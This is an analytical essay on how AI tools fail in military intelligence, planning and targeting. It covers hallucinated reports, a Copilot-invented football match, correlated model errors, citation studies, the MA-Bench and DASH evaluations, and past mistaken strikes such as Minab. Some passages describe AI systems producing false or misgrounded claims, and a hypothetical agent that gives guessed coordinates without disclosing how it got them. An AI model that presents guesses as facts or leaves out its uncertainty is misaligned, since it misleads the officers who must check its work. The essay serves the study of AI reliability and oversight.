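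CNN's sources gave some reasons why nobody did. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* relays their view that AI has put analysts under pressure to produce and share reports faster, and that younger analysts in particular question the tools too little. One source said that similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. That is plausible, but a single unnamed source isn't enough to estimate how often they occur. Mistakes that a supervisor catches in the first hour or that nobody ever notices rarely reach the press.

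### An invented football match

A British police case is better documented, because it led to parliamentary hearings and an official review. In October 2025 a safety group in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a November match at Aston Villa. The group relied on a West Midlands Police security assessment, whose list of the club's earlier matches included one against West Ham that had never taken place.

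The force's chief constable, Craig Guildford, told a committee of MPs in January 2026 that the force did not use AI and that the false match came from a Google search. Days later he corrected himself in a letter to the committee. The match had come from Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot built into the company's office software, and Guildford had not known how his force produced the document he was defending. Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reviewed the affair that month and found several other inaccuracies in the force's case. He attributed them largely to confirmation bias, because the force had looked for evidence that supported a ban. Guildford retired soon afterwards.

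The invented match was much easier to check than the ship's cargo. Anyone could have looked up West Ham's past fixtures in a minute, without secret intelligence or technical knowledge, and the force had weeks to do it, not just the last moments before a boarding. The error still got through. Like the nuclear cargo, it fitted what people expected to find, and nobody had a particular reason to doubt it. An easy check therefore offers little protection unless someone is responsible for making it.

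Cooke's findings suggest that the police force would probably have recommended a ban even without the West Ham match, which limits how much of the recommendation can be blamed on the chatbot. In the ship case, the whole operation depended on the report, and apparently no other evidence supported it.

### Several reports, one source

A claim from one source becomes more dangerous when it reappears through different channels and so looks independently confirmed. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting. Suppose the ship report enters a shared database. An agent at another headquarters finds it and includes the nuclear cargo in a morning summary. Staff at a third organisation cite the summary in a threat assessment. An analyst who then searches for confirmation finds three documents from three organisations, all based on one chatbot answer. If the first command withdraws its report,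 the other two documents may stay in circulation.

A short calculation shows why the difference matters. Suppose that one in a hundred suspicious ships carries nuclear components, and that an analyst's report flags 90 percent of those ships but also 10 percent of the others. The table gives the probability that a flagged ship carries nuclear components.

| Number of reports | If the reports are independent | If all repeat the first |
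|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 percent | 8 percent |
| 2 | 45 percent | 8 percent |
| 3 | 88 percent | 8 percent |

Three independent reports would justify serious preparations, but a commander who sees only the conclusions cannot distinguish them from three copies of one report, which justify no more than the original alone.

Agencies that share a model can create the same problem without copying each other. If two agencies give the same documents to the same model, they are likely to get the same mistake, because the mistake comes from the model's training. Yarhi-Milo calls the result "synthetic consensus", and expects it because the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the State Department and the armed services will probably all rely on the same underlying models and overlapping data. CNN's sources complained that different parts of the government use different tools under different rules. However,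 a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", so tools with different names may still contain the same model.

Buying models from different companies is only a limited safeguard, because the models can make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the errors of many models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models tended to make similar errors even when they came from different developers, perhaps because developers train on much the same text. Agreement between ChatGPT and Gemini is still some evidence that a claim is true, but it is weaker than agreement between two people who have examined separate evidence. A photograph of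 the cargo or an inspection in port would be a better check than a second model's opinion of the same manifest.

Many outlets carried the story of the ship, including Ynet in Israel, Știrile ProTV in Romania and Perfil in Argentina, but they all depend on CNN's four sources. The number of articles therefore makes the case look much better established than it is. Some details also changed. The "components of a nuclear weapons program" in CNN's report became "nuclear arms on board" in TechRadar's headline. The Maritime Executive adds that the ship continued on its commercial voyage, which is likely, but it names no source for this other than CNN.

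### Whether citations solve the problem

One remedy is to require a source for every claim a model writes. Directive 206 already requires this of analysts, and many commercial tools add links or footnotes automatically. Citations help against pure invention. If the police assessment had needed a match report for each fixture, the officer would probably not have found one for the invented West Ham match. Citations also make circular reporting visible, as long as each document cites the original source rather than the last document to repeat it.

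They work less well when the source is real but does not support the claim. The ship report could have cited the real manifest and still reached a false conclusion. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, call such claims "misgrounded". They put more than 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which search a database of real cases and statutes before they answer. The tools gave false or misgrounded answers between 17 and 33 percent of the time, although one vendor had advertised hallucination-free citations.

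Medical answers show the same weakness. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, split answers into single statements and compared each with the source the model cited. When GPT-4o had web search, the sources did not support about 30 percent of its statements. Both studies tested models that have since been replaced, so current rates may well be lower. Removing the weakness entirely is harder, because finding a document on the right topic is much easier than establishing that it proves a particular point.

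Citations can do harm if nobody opens them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding and colleagues showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted the answers more when they had citations, even random ones, and trusted them less when they checked the citations. A footnote under the nuclear claim might have made the ship report more convincing to officials in a hurry.

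A stricter rule would require the exact passage along with the reference. Software can then catch invented quotations and manifest entries with almost no effort by checking that the quoted words appear in the source. It cannot confirm that "vacuum pumps, 40 units" means a nuclear weapons programme. For that inference, the report needs a separate sentence, marked as a judgement, in which a named analyst explains why the pumps point to enrichment and which ordinary uses the analyst has ruled out. Someone then has to read that sentence critically, which a busy staff may not have time to do.

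Secrecy can also prevent officers from checking citations, a problem that lawyers and doctors rarely face. The officer planning a boarding may not be cleared to see the intercepts behind a report, so even an accurate citation could lead to a document the officer isn't allowed to open. Someone with access would have to check the passage for the officer and sign the result before the aircraft take off.

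## Plans that leave out or overstate what matters

An officer can confirm that a plan's statements are true by opening every citation, but this won't show whether the plan leaves out something the operation needs. Suppose a brigade has to cross a river, and an agent drafts the plan from the staff's documents. Every statement in the draft is true, including the route, fuel figures and enemy positions, but it leaves out the 40-tonne limit on the only bridge, which appears in an engineer's annex. The brigade's tanks weigh more than 60 tonnes, so they can't cross.

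An omission like this is harder to find than an invented fact because there is no sentence to check. To notice it, a reviewer has to know beforehand what a good plan for the crossing would contain.

A plan can also overstate what the staff knows. If the intelligence section has moderate confidence that a militia attacked a port, but the plan states this as fact, planners may stop preparing for the possibility that someone else did it.

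Denzel (2026), a Marine planner at US Forces Japan, used Claude, through Maven, and other models for campaign planning with his colleagues. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, he reports that models readily produce coherent plans that give every objective similar weight. A commander with limited forces has to put one objective first and accept risk elsewhere, and a balanced draft can make it hard to notice that nobody has made that choice. Denzel's evidence is his own experience at one headquarters, and he accepts that staffs wrote such plans before they had AI.

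### How MA-Bench grades a brief

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of omissions. It tested twenty language models on mission analysis, the planning step that defines the problem.

Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises set in real places. Each consists of ten to twelve documents, such as orders, intelligence summaries, legal annexes and the commander's guidance, and runs to roughly 6,000 to 40,000 words in total. The documents are deliberately incomplete, and they include unconfirmed reports and some conflicting figures from different headquarters. In one crisis, Gulf Guardian, the American president has declared a no-fly zone over the Cuban coast to protect civilians, without a mandate from the UN Security Council. He has also told the military to plan for regime change in case he orders it later. Planners have to keep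 the two tasks visibly separate, or they will lend weight to Russian and Chinese claims that protecting civilians is a pretext for invasion.

Each model received all the documents in one prompt and wrote a brief of at most 3,000 words under twelve headings. The experts had prepared 1,257 yes-or-no items, between 74 and 170 for each crisis. About a third cover facts that one document states outright, another third cover conclusions that combine several facts, and slightly more than a third cover judgments that appear in no document, such as the need to keep civilian protection apart from regime change.

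Of the 1,257 items, 1,100 are requirements that the brief should meet. A requirement is worth 9 points if missing it would break the analysis, 5 if missing it would seriously weaken the analysis, and 2 if it adds a useful nuance. The other 157 items are wrong moves that the brief should avoid. The brief loses 5 points for a wrong move the staff could recover from and 9 for a critical one.

Another language model, GPT-5.6, judged the briefs. It compared each brief with the items but never saw the original documents, and it gave no partial credit. The severity-weighted score is

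S = (M − W) / T

where M is the total weight of the requirements the brief met, W is the total weight of the wrong moves it made, and T is the total weight of all the requirements.

Suppose the river-crossing brief were scored on only four items. It earns 9 points for mentioning the bridge's limit, 5 for naming the unit that will secure the far bank and 2 for giving the hour of sunrise, so T is 16. It loses 9 points if it makes the wrong move of treating an unconfirmed report that the far bank is clear as fact. A brief that covers the bridge and the unit, and makes no wrong move, scores 14/16, or 0.875. A brief that covers all three items but declares the far bank clear scores (16 − 9)/16, or 0.44, which is half as much even though the brief is more complete. A brief that only declares the far bank clear scores −0.56.

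### What the models left out

The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right and scored 0.574. The worst, Google's small Gemma 4 31B, got 38 percent right and scored 0.302. Both percentages include credit for each wrong move that a brief avoided. Without that credit, Muse Spark met 59 percent of the requirements.

Across the sixteen models in the main comparison, briefs met 58 percent of the requirements to report stated facts, 49 percent of those to combine several facts, and 33 percent of those to infer a judgment. Every model's scores fell in this order. The models did best on the limits set by higher headquarters (72 percent) and worst on the information the commander would need for later decisions (31 percent).

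Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then sorted the 31,882 cases of an unmet requirement by searching for keywords in the judge's explanations. In 60 percent of cases, the brief had left the point out. In another 8 percent it covered the point incompletely, and in fewer than 3 percent it put the content under the wrong heading. Wrong or unsupported content accounted for less than 2 percent. The keyword search could not classify the remaining 28 percent, so all these shares could be somewhat higher.

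One clear omission comes from the Cuban crisis, where a table in the documents names seven governments that might help with patrols or take in refugees. A brief by Claude Opus 5 cited the table three times but mentioned only "willing regional partners". The citations led to a genuine source, but an officer relying on the brief alone would not have known which embassies to call. In another run on the same documents, the same model named all seven.

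The same brief also contained all the facts needed for an inference it did not make. It listed the Cuban regime's weaknesses in one section and called for the release of evidence of the killings in another, but it never explained how protecting civilians would itself weaken a regime that depends on coercion and on blaming others.

Some of the omissions were caused by the word limit, which cut off everything after 3,000 words and shortened 27 of Claude Opus 5's 30 briefs. Without the limit, the average score rose by about 0.1, and Claude moved from third place to first with 0.699. GPT-6 Astra never reached the limit but scored only 0.485. When the limit was removed, it wrote three times as much and gained 0.078, but the reader had to find the important points in 7,000 words. Setting the models to reason for longer changed scores by at most 0.08 and did not always raise them.

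Another nine briefs were incomplete because Anthropic's content filter stopped Claude Fable 5.1 mid-sentence, without a refusal message. This happened on all five of its attempts at one crisis and four of five at another. A staff would notice the cutoff but would still not have a complete brief.

### Few false statements, several wrong moves

The average brief missed 59 of the 110 requirements for its crisis, and wrong or unsupported content accounted for only about one of those misses, or less than 2 percent. The judge counted wrong moves separately, against a list of about sixteen possible ones per crisis. The average brief made four of them, and the averages for individual models fell between three and five.

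A brief can meet a requirement and make a wrong move in the same sentence. In a crisis called Jagged Anvil, an intelligence summary names an Iranian proxy as responsible, but with only moderate confidence. A brief that presents this attribution as confirmed names the right group but leaves out the uncertainty. The experts classed this wrong move as critical.

Wrong moves were especially common under the heading for known facts, where models made 44 percent of the possible ones. The heading may contribute, because a model that has to fill a list of facts may include doubtful reports without their qualifications. Planners are supposed to confirm or reject their assumptions as the operation approaches, for example by sending a drone, but they won't check a doubtful report that the plan lists as a fact.

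Models that wrote more complete briefs sometimes made more wrong moves. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest, 3.1 per brief, although four models scored higher overall. Kimi K3 met slightly more requirements than Astra but made 5.0 wrong moves per brief. A staff with good analysts might prefer Astra, because analysts can add missing points more easily than they can spot an uncertain claim stated as fact.

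MA-Bench measures invented facts poorly, so the figure of less than 2 percent is not a hallucination rate. The judge was not given the documents and could detect only the wrong moves that the experts had foreseen. If a brief invented a fuel depot, the judge would probably miss it unless the depot conflicted with one of the items.

### How far to trust the scores

MA-Bench's biggest gap is that it has no briefs written by people, so it is unknown whether officers would score above 62 percent. A human planning team needs a week or more to write a brief, and the researchers used their experts' time on the items instead. Officers might also miss a lot, since 3,000 words for an average of 126 items leaves about 24 words for each. The scores can show which kinds of judgment models tend to miss, but not that a model does worse than a human planning team.

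The model used as judge was reasonably reliable, at least for omissions. Four trained planners graded a sample of 190 verdicts. They reached a majority on 164, and the judge agreed with that majority 78 percent of the time. The planners often disagreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and adding the judge as a fifth member left this almost unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded the briefs and ranked the models in nearly the same order. With only ten crises, however, the differences between models ranked next to each other are too small to be meaningful.

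The count of wrong moves is less certain. On 22 verdicts about critical wrong moves, the judge agreed with the planners' majority only 64 percent of the time. If the verdicts are taken at face value, the judge found the mistake in ten cases and the planners in two. The grading instructions may have confused people, because a "pass" on these items meant that the brief had made the mistake, and the researchers corrected thirteen such items before the main test. Even so, the true number of wrong moves per brief could be well below three to five.

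Three of the four researchers work for Scale AI, which sells planning software to the Pentagon. Low scores for models on their own could help the company sell systems built around those models. But the researchers have published the documents, items, briefs and verdicts, so anyone can check the grading. They tested models responding to a single prompt, not agents. An agent that could return to the documents and check its draft for gaps might leave out less.

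### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has reported much better results for a later planning step, developing courses of action. In 2025 it held three experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software teams, most of them from private companies, had about two weeks to build tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. Press reports on the machines' plans seem to conflict because they describe different experiments, tasks and tools. They include figures of 97 percent viable and 70 percent valid, and a general's warning that some plans would not work.

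| | DASH 1, April 2025 | DASH 2, July 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | Match weapons to targets | Develop courses of action across air, sea, space and cyber |
| Speed | Decisions seven times faster with software | Ten options in about 8 seconds, against three in 16 minutes for officers | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for officers |
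| Quality | Error rate similar to that of humans | Error rate similar to that of humans, with one tool about 70 percent valid | Best tool 97 percent viable, officers 48 percent |

The DASH 1 results come from an official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025). They provide little evidence about complete plans, because the software only had to suggest suitable actions.

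Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the software's options in DASH 2 "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He gave the example of a tool that proposes an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud over the target. This error is an omission, because the weapon exists and suits the target and the tool has only left out the weather, although the headline of The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* calls such errors hallucinations.

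The 70 percent figure also comes from DASH 2, but it describes a single company's tool. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiments, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that one correction to the algorithm would have raised the figure above 90 percent. He also said that the software's error rates were similar to those of humans, and the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports the same. This is consistent with the general's warning, because the software produced thirty times as many options as the officers and so, at the same error rate, about thirty times as many bad ones. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 options for about twenty problems in an hour, far more than anyone could check.

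Even the speedup in DASH 2 depends on how it is counted. Ohlund said recommendations came 16 times faster. The general's figures of 8 seconds and 16 minutes imply a factor of 120, and Breaking Defense arrived at 400 by comparing options per second.

The 97 percent comes from DASH 3 and describes only the best tool. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives no figure for the others. Ohlund said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the company behind this tool had prepared the data by reformatting every spreadsheet and converting the written guidance. The officers' 48 percent comes from a test meant to overload them. They had to solve unfamiliar problems under time pressure, and one participant had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Ohlund added that none of the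 tools was ready for operational use.

He also said that his team had observed no hallucinations in DASH 3. This does not show whether the tools still omit things like cloud cover, because the simulation could not fully represent weather. The organisers instead announced the effects of weather by hand, for example by declaring an airfield closed. The Air Force did not name the companies, and it is unclear how many of the tools used language models.

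A score of 97 percent in DASH 3 is compatible with 62 percent in MA-Bench because the DASH tools received about twenty pages of background and a problem that people had already defined, while the models in MA-Bench had to define the problem themselves. If the mission analysis leaves out the bridge's 40-tonne limit, even a very good planning tool can quickly produce ten plans that send tanks over the bridge.

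In May 2026 the Air Force ran an experiment that connected several tools. One identified what was on the battlefield, a second matched capabilities to it, and a third developed courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes a captain whose team completed five or six tasks in the time that one used to take. Ohlund said the data was still being analyzed and gave no figure for how many of the resulting plans would have worked.

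### Staff colleges and wargames

Trials with officers offer weaker measurements, but they show how people react to an incomplete plan. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025. One team got a plan from Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The plan looked sound but did not account for limited resources. The players took thirty minutes to notice, and one of them still defended it: "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reports that Donovan lacked computational and geospatial reasoning. That would make it unreliable for checking whether supplies and distances allow a plan to work.

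In another exercise that month, Army strategists drafted an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. The scenario didn't mention Taiwan, and neither the strategists nor Donovan brought it up. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot by its nature reason about situations without precedent. One exercise with an older model is weak support for such a broad claim, and they call their own evidence anecdotal. In MA-Bench, newer models did make a third of the judgments that no document stated. A more cautious conclusion is that a staff can't count on a model to supply what the staff has forgotten.

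Officers may also turn to models where omissions do the most harm. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) reports on four exercises at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College in which some students had a language model. The students used it most during mission analysis and when they worked outside their own field. One artillery officer was much keener to use it when he had to act as a logistics planner. This was reasonable, because a model can explain the basics of an unfamiliar job, but an artillery officer is also less likely than a logistician to notice what the plan leaves out. The evidence consists of surveys and usage records, and the trial did not measure the quality of the plans.

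Denzel recommends having a model produce several competing drafts and looking for where each breaks down. At US Forces Japan, this showed the planners that no single description of the command's role fitted all its duties, so they advised the commander to keep three separate roles. Comparing drafts can also reveal facts that only some of them contain, such as the seven governments in the Cuban crisis. It can't reveal what every draft leaves out, so officers also need to write their own list before they read the model's version. Wilcox and Metcalf likewise want planners to think a problem through before they consult a model, because the team in their wargame found it hard to abandon the first plan it saw.

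## Wrong or outdated data behind mistaken strikes

A complete plan with an accurate citation for every sentence can still send a missile into the wrong building if the records it cites are wrong. This is a data error, meaning that the information was false or out of date before any software read it, whereas in a model error the model produces something false from correct information. American forces killed civilians and their own soldiers because of data errors long before they had language models. Officials later explained several of these strikes in detail, including which checks should have prevented them.

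### Four strikes between 1999 and 2021

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had proposed a different target, the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred metres away. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told a House committee that July that a CIA officer had the arms agency's street address but no map that marked the building, so he estimated its position from house numbers on a parallel street. Tenet said that methods like this, which soldiers use to find their way on foot, were unsuitable for aiming bombs.

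Planners then checked the position against databases of embassies, hospitals and other sites that aircraft must not hit. China had moved its embassy in 1996, but the databases still had the old address, although American diplomats had visited the new building. One intelligence officer doubted that the target was the arms agency and told colleagues before the strike, but nobody senior enough to stop it heard about his doubts. China rejected the American explanation as unconvincing.

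On 5 December 2001 an American bomb hit an American command post north of Kandahar, Afghanistan, killing three American soldiers and at least five Afghan allies. The following March, a senior defence official told the Washington Post that an Air Force controller on the ground had used a handheld GPS receiver to give a Navy jet the coordinates of a Taliban position in degrees, minutes and seconds. He then recalculated them in decimal degrees, the format a B-52 bomber needed, and the receiver's battery died. When he replaced it, the receiver started up showing its own position, as it was designed to do. The controller didn't realise this and read those coordinates to the bomber, which dropped a satellite-guided bomb on them.

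An American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, northern Afghanistan, for about half an hour on 3 October 2015. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that ran the hospital, counted 42 dead. General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, presented the military inquiry's findings that November. The crew was supposed to attack a government intelligence compound that the Taliban had captured, and it had the right coordinates. But the aircraft had taken off early, without its list of protected sites, and its data link had failed. It then left its planned path to avoid a possible missile, and from its new position its sensors pointed to an empty field. The crew looked for a nearby building that matched a verbal description of the compound and settled on the hospital. The sensors later pointed to the correct compound, but the crew trusted the description over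 the sensors.

The Americans still had two chances to save the hospital. About a minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to its headquarters. The hospital was on the headquarters' no-strike list, and MSF had sent the coordinates again only days earlier, but nobody noticed the match. Twelve minutes into the attack, MSF telephoned the Americans. They needed another 17 minutes to understand what was happening, and by then the gunship had stopped firing.

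The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021 resulted from misread surveillance rather than a wrong address. A suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members at the city's airport three days earlier, and analysts had intelligence that another attacker would use a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in Kabul. They followed one for about eight hours and mistook its driver's errands for preparations for an attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. The missile killed him and nine others, seven of them children. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and said that a child was visible on video two minutes before the launch. CNN reported that the CIA had warned of civilians, but only seconds before the missile hit.

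### The Minab school

After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon built up teams that help planners avoid harming civilians. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of these teams by 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran. That day, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people. The most detailed account of the causes is a Bloomberg investigation from September, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Bloomberg's reporters spoke to more than two dozen unnamed people, some of whom took part in the Pentagon's investigation.

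The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. Satellite images suggest that walls and new entrances had fully separated the two by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The compound next door was still a target, and *Schools Under Fire*, by da Mata and Samimi, reports that the attack also hit twelve structures there. The American record was therefore right about the compound but wrong about one building on its former grounds. That probably made the error harder to notice than if the school had been in a residential district.

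One American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which planners use to develop targets. Zee News reports that reviewers looked at the building again in later years and still did not update the main database.

The Free Press Journal cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials relied on satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, because a picture from 2019 should have shown the painted walls and the pitch. The officials' images may have been older than reported or less sharp. Or they may have shown the building clearly but nobody recognised it as a school, in which case newer pictures alone might not have helped.

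The planners were also in a hurry. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first blow, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. The Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list, so staff entered the school in the Maven targeting platform as a Guard facility, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Laurie Blank, a former Pentagon legal adviser, told Bloomberg that such haste differs from that of a force under attack, which has no time to plan. The United States chose when to start this war, so it could have taken longer to check its list.

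Hegseth's cuts had reduced the civilian-harm team at Central Command from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. Such reviews had been routine in recent years but were not compulsory, and commanders had also decided to keep the team out of planning. It is uncertain whether a review would have saved the school, but these teams map the civilian surroundings of a target and look for places such as openly operating schools.

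CNN's sources describe a more deliberate failure. Three of them said officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* adds that senior commanders did so for "expediency", and that the sources consider this a direct cause of the strike. Their account can be true even though the 2019 note about this building never reached the planners, because the warnings that reached commanders were general ones about the data being old. If CNN's sources are right, a better search for old records would have helped only if commanders had waited for the results.

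### What investigators have concluded

An independent fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council reported on 17 September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The experts concluded that the building was the intended point of impact, and ruled out a stray missile or collateral damage from the attack on the compound, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The crime they named is launching an indiscriminate attack, because the United States knew of "a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly, as The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* quotes them. Their reported reasoning does not depend on the Americans having known that the building was a school, so the summary in Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) on the website Antiwar.com,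 that the United States "intentionally targeted a school building", is easy to misread.

The law of war requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The White House and the State Department later rejected a UN report, and the White House called the Human Rights Council's work "unserious nonsense".

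The Straits Times also reports the mission's finding that the Americans relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Bloomberg blames the old classification. If both are right, planners had two bad reasons to strike the building. They may have believed the intelligence about the commander because of the old classification, since his presence would seem much more plausible at a Guard facility than at a primary school.

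The Pentagon had not published its own findings on the Iranian school strike by mid-October. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that investigators had preliminarily found the United States responsible and that outdated targeting data might be the reason. Two days later Hegseth said a general from outside Central Command would lead a formal investigation, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. CNN's sources said Central Command received findings in April but wanted to look further into mistakes that went back years. By early July nobody had ordered the full intelligence review that usually follows a notable strike.

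In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest (The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The provision would have little effect while the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is still going on, as it did in October. But officials had told Bloomberg that the work had been nearly complete for months.

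### The number of dead

Published death tolls range from 156 to 180, and the higher ones mostly date from March. That month, Fox News reported Iranian government claims of 168 to 180, Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* gave 165 or more, and OHCHR's *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk* (2026) cited "a reported 168".

Other counts are lower and agree closely. The UN mission confirmed 157 dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, according to Al-Ahed News' *UN Finds ‘Reasonable Grounds’ for US War Crimes in Iran*. Al-Ahed is linked to Hezbollah, but its figures are consistent with Bloomberg's, which are more than 150 dead and at least 123 children. Gulf News gives at least 178 dead for Minab and a second strike combined. Subtracting the 22 it gives for the second strike leaves 156 for Minab, which is also the Iranian authorities' figure in da Mata and Samimi's article.

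The Republican congressman Thomas Massie also spoke of at least 156 dead, according to Mehr News Agency's *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب*. He listed at least 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents trying to get their children out, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician from a nearby clinic, and a teacher's unborn child. A count that leaves out the unborn child would be one lower. The best estimate is therefore about 156 dead, including at least 120 children. The US government has not confirmed any figure.

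Sources also disagree about how many missiles hit and when. Bloomberg reports two, and Just Security three in rapid succession, while a Fox News photo caption mentions two strikes about 40 minutes apart. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) reports that the provincial governor gave the time as 10.45, and Mehr gives about 11.15. Those times would fit two separate strikes, but one of them may be imprecise. The interval matters because 40 minutes might have been enough for someone to examine the first impact and stop a second missile.

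### What Maven did and did not do

No published evidence suggests that a language model invented the military facility in Minab. The false classification had been in the database for years. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* relays an account that blames old data and a hurried, software-supported process, not a language model. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* notes that Claude was part of Maven at the time, but nobody has shown publicly whether it processed the school's record. If it did, even an accurate summary of that record would have described the school as a Guard facility.

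The officials who spoke to Bloomberg complained that some of Central Command's staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It did not, and it is unclear why they thought it would. A Palantir spokesperson denied that the company was responsible for the data in Maven or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and said no evidence showed its software was at fault.

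These statements are compatible, because software can meet its contract while its users count on a check that it does not perform. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that users of such tools often develop expectations that differ from the contract. An officer who sees no warning beside a target may conclude that the software compared the record with newer intelligence and found nothing wrong. If the screen had stated that Maven did not check the age of its sources, the same officer might have looked up the date of the last image.

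After the strike, Palantir added functions that recheck the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies and anything that would disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the functions had already caught some anomalies. This is weak evidence that they work, because we don't know how many errors they missed or how many legitimate targets they flagged. A better test would be to run them on the target files as they stood on 27 February, the day before the strike. If they search only the data in Maven, they may find nothing wrong with the school, because the 2019 note was in another system.

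### Whether an agent would have caught the errors

Most of these strikes involved more than one type of error, and an agent would have had a different effect on each type.

| Type of error | Where it occurred | Check that failed | Likely effect of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong coordinate | Belgrade, Kandahar | Comparing the position with a second source | Catches it if it has a second source, otherwise repeats or hides it |
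| Stale record | Belgrade, Minab | Looking the site up in databases that nobody had updated | Repeats it, unless it can search elsewhere |
| Mistaken identity | Kunduz, Kabul | Comparing coordinates with the no-strike list, or looking for an innocent explanation | Could catch Kunduz, might reinforce Kabul |
| Warning that never arrived in time | Belgrade, Kunduz, Kabul, Minab | Getting the warning to someone who could stop the strike | Could deliver it, or leave it out of a summary |

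Wrong coordinates are the easiest data errors to catch, and ordinary software can do most of the checking. Near Kandahar, the controller had already given the Navy jet the Taliban position in another format. To convert that format to decimal degrees, a program divides the minutes by 60 and the seconds by 3,600 and adds both to the degrees. To use illustrative numbers, a latitude of 31° 48′ 36″ becomes 31.81°. If the controller had then read out 31.80° to the bomber, he would have given a point more than a kilometre away. The program could have prompted him to choose between the two positions, or warned him that American troops were at the second one. An agent that received only the second position would have formatted it correctly and passed on the error.

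A language-model agent could have hidden the error in Belgrade. If someone had asked it for the arms agency's coordinates and it had no map that marked the building, it might have estimated them from neighbouring house numbers, as the CIA officer did. It could then have given a position to the nearest metre without mentioning the method, and whoever used the coordinates next would have had no reason to suspect they were a guess.

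An agent would probably repeat an outdated record unchanged. An agent drafting a target file from the main database would have called the Minab school a Guard naval facility. It might also have left out the date of the last satellite image, and that date could have made an officer suspicious. Asking the agent to check the entry against other databases helps only if someone has updated them independently. In Belgrade, several databases listed the embassy at its old address, and an agent could have reported the match as confirmation.

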